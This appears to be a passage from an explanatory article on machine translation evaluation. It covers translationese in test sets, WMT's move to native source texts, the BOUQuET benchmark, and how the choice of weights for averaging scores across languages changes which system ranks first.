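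All 17 directions had higher scores on translated text, though the difference was sometimes tiny. The effect tended to be largest where quality was lowest, so translated text made the gaps between languages look smaller. German leads Finnish by 27 points on original text and by 15 on translated text. Zhang and Toral warn that this could inflate expectations for languages with few resources. Their correlation between low quality and a large effect is partly a product of the calculation, because the score on original text is used to measure both. They found no clear link between the size of the effect and how closely related the two languages were.

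Translationese may not be the only cause. The translated half of the English-into-Finnish test was first written in Finnish, presumably for Finnish readers, so the two halves also differ in subject matter. Translating that half into Finnish returns Finnish names and institutions to their original language, which Yao and colleagues expected to make translation easier.

Rankings changed too, though most systems stayed within the same group of statistically tied entries. The most extreme case was a rule-based Russian-to-English system from the company PROMT, which in 2016 ranked fifth on the full test set but tied for first when only text originally written in Russian was counted.

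The make-up of the test set also affected a well-known 2018 claim that a machine had matched human translators at translating Chinese into English. According to Zhang and Toral, a re-examination found that the human translation was better on sentences originally written in Chinese, but that there was no significant difference on sentences that had been translated into Chinese. *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham, 2019) recommends leaving translated source text out of test sets. It also points out that a test with too few ratings can produce a tie between human and machine simply because it cannot detect the difference.

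These systems are all at least eight years old. If the effect shrinks as quality rises, it may be small for the best current models in the larger languages, but it could still matter for languages they translate badly. Every FLORES+ test of translation into English starts from translated text, while every test out of English starts from original text. Models translate from low-resource languages better than into them, and some of that difference on FLORES+ could arise because the translated source text is simpler.

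### The price of native source texts

WMT now follows Graham's advice. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues used only texts first written in the source language, which was Czech, English or Japanese. Scores from different source languages therefore come from different material:

- The English news consists of opinion pieces, while the Czech and Japanese news covers all kinds of articles.
- The English fiction is a fan story from 2025, the Japanese fiction dates from 1938 and 1942, and there is no Czech fiction.
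- The English social media texts are public posts, while the Czech ones are mostly private messages between Czech and Ukrainian speakers.
- Only Czech has educational texts.

If a system scores higher from Czech into Ukrainian than from English into Ukrainian, the cause may be that Czech and Ukrainian are closely related, or that private messages are easier to translate than opinion pieces. Under the old method, the Czech–English test at least had the same content in both directions.

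Removing easier documents also affects what the scores mean. For speech, the organisers discarded 90% of the clips at this stage and about two thirds of the rest by hand. Keeping the hardest texts helps to tell strong systems apart, but the average score on them understates how well a system would translate ordinary news.

Native source text does not make a test set's content more international. In 2026, 19 of the 23 language pairs listed by WMT start from English, so WMT tests translation into Thai, Kazakh and Northern Sámi on English-language news and social media.

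For *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025), linguists wrote 250 new sentences each in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish and translated them into English. The sentences form paragraphs of eight kinds, including stories, conversations, instructions and social media comments. No model could have trained on them at first, because they had never been published. Volunteers can translate the collection from whichever of these languages they know best, which helps because people who speak both Guarani and Spanish, for instance, are much easier to find than people who speak both Guarani and English. Alastruey and colleagues report that the collection covered 275 languages by March 2026.

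BOUQuET, like FLORES+, has the same content in every language. Each sentence was first written in only one language, so its versions in the others are translations. A seventh of the initial 1,750 sentences are original text when the source language is Hindi, and none are when it is Guarani or English.

| Test set | Same content in every language | Original source text |
|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | Yes | Only from English |
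| WMT 2025 | Only for pairs with the same source language | Always |
| BOUQuET | Yes | A seventh of the sentences, from seven languages |

An evaluator could test translation from Hindi on only the 250 sentences originally written in Hindi, and translation from Russian on only the 250 originally written in Russian. Both tests would then use original source text, but they would be small and would differ in content.

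BOUQuET's guidelines cover grammar, levels of formality and kinds of text in detail, but they don't require a balance among the countries the sentences are about. BOUQuET also keeps its sentences fairly simple so that non-experts can translate them. This makes adding languages cheaper, but simple sentences may not show differences between the strongest systems.

In the first tests, three systems translated the English version of BOUQuET into the seven original languages, and Andrews and colleagues scored the translations with COMET and MetricX, without references. They did the same with NLLB-MD, an older set of chat, news and health texts. On NLLB-MD, both metrics ranked GPT-4o first, a small Llama model second and NLLB third. On BOUQuET, COMET still ranked GPT-4o first, but MetricX ranked it last and Llama first. COMET's order for the other two systems is uncertain because NLLB's published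 scores for single languages average 0.75, not the 0.77 the paper reports. The researchers suspect that the metrics work less well on BOUQuET's wider range of texts. A more varied test set may therefore need better metrics, or people, to score it.

### Averaging over languages

Even with a perfect test set in every language, someone who wants a single figure for a system has to decide how much each language counts. Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, put this choice into a formula. The utility of a system in a language, u, is its score divided by the best possible score, or by the score of the best-served language if nobody knows the best possible one. The weight of a language, d, depends on its number of speakers, n:

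d = n^τ / (sum of n^τ over all languages)

M = sum of d × u over all languages

If the exponent τ is 1, each language counts in proportion to its speakers. If τ is 0, all languages count equally, and values in between give weightings between these two. The result, M, runs from 0, when nobody benefits, to 1, when every language has perfect technology.

The table compares three invented systems on three languages, with 100 million, 16 million and 4 million speakers. The last column uses a different rule, judging each system by the language it translates worst.

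| System | 100 million | 16 million | 4 million | By speakers (τ = 1) | Compromise (τ = 0.5) | Equal (τ = 0) | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Weighted by speakers, C's average is (100 × 0.90 + 16 × 0.50 + 4 × 0.30) / 120, or 0.83. C scores highest with this weighting, D scores highest with equal weights and with the compromise, and E scores highest if only the worst-served language counts.

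Weighting by speakers treats people equally, so a company that wants to help as many users as possible would reasonably choose C. But the weights make small languages almost irrelevant. Raising C's utility in the largest language from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.042 to its average, while making it perfect in the smallest adds only 0.023. The formula also leaves out how much people need translation. Speakers of small languages may need it more often, because less has been written in their own language, but many of them also speak a larger language that systems already handle well.

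Weighting all languages equally keeps the largest ones from dominating the average, but a language with a few hundred speakers then counts as much as Mandarin. The average also depends heavily on which languages are included. A system with a utility of 0.9 in 100 languages and zero in the rest averages 0.9 over those 100, but only 0.014 over the roughly 6,500 that Blasi and colleagues count. Published averages nearly always cover only the languages that have a test set.

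The choice of τ also affects where developers should put their effort. Blasi and colleagues calculated which languages would raise M most if systems improved in them. Weighting languages by number of speakers puts Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish on the list, although they already have good technology. Intermediate weights give priority to languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers and poor technology. Nearly equal weights give priority to languages with very small communities, such as Northern Sámi and Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia.

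Blasi and colleagues used BLEU to score machine translation. BLEU favours some languages over others, and this bias carries over into u whatever weights are chosen. They also acknowledge that a translation's usefulness may not rise in proportion to its score. An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 may leave it useless, while an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 could make it readable.

Judging a system by its worst-served language has the clearest moral appeal, but the verdict then depends on a single score, often the least reliable one. At WMT 2025, that language would have been Maasai, and the ranking of the leading systems would have depended on noise. An average over the worst-served tenth of languages would be more stable, provided that people can judge the output in those languages.

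Other measures capture only how even quality is across languages, not how high it is. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) calls a model fair if its average prediction error is exactly the same in every language. *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology* (2022), a study of Indian languages, uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all languages are served equally well and close to 1 when only one language is served at all. The coefficient is 0.24 for system C, 0.13 for D and 0.02 for E.

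By these standards, E is the best of the three, but a system that scored 0.10 in every language would also rank first. A developer could even improve the figure by making German worse. An evaluation that measures evenness therefore needs to measure quality too, as *GlobalBench* (2023) does.

Evaluators can apply the same weights to groups within a language. Blasi and colleagues did this for question answering in Swahili and found that speakers of the coastal variety in Tanzania got about 10% less utility than speakers in Kenya. Population is a less suitable weight when texts are grouped by the place they are about. People in Singapore read about the United States as well as Singapore, so Singapore's population doesn't measure how often people need to translate texts set there. Counts of what people submit for translation would be a better guide, but mainly the companies that run the services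 have them.
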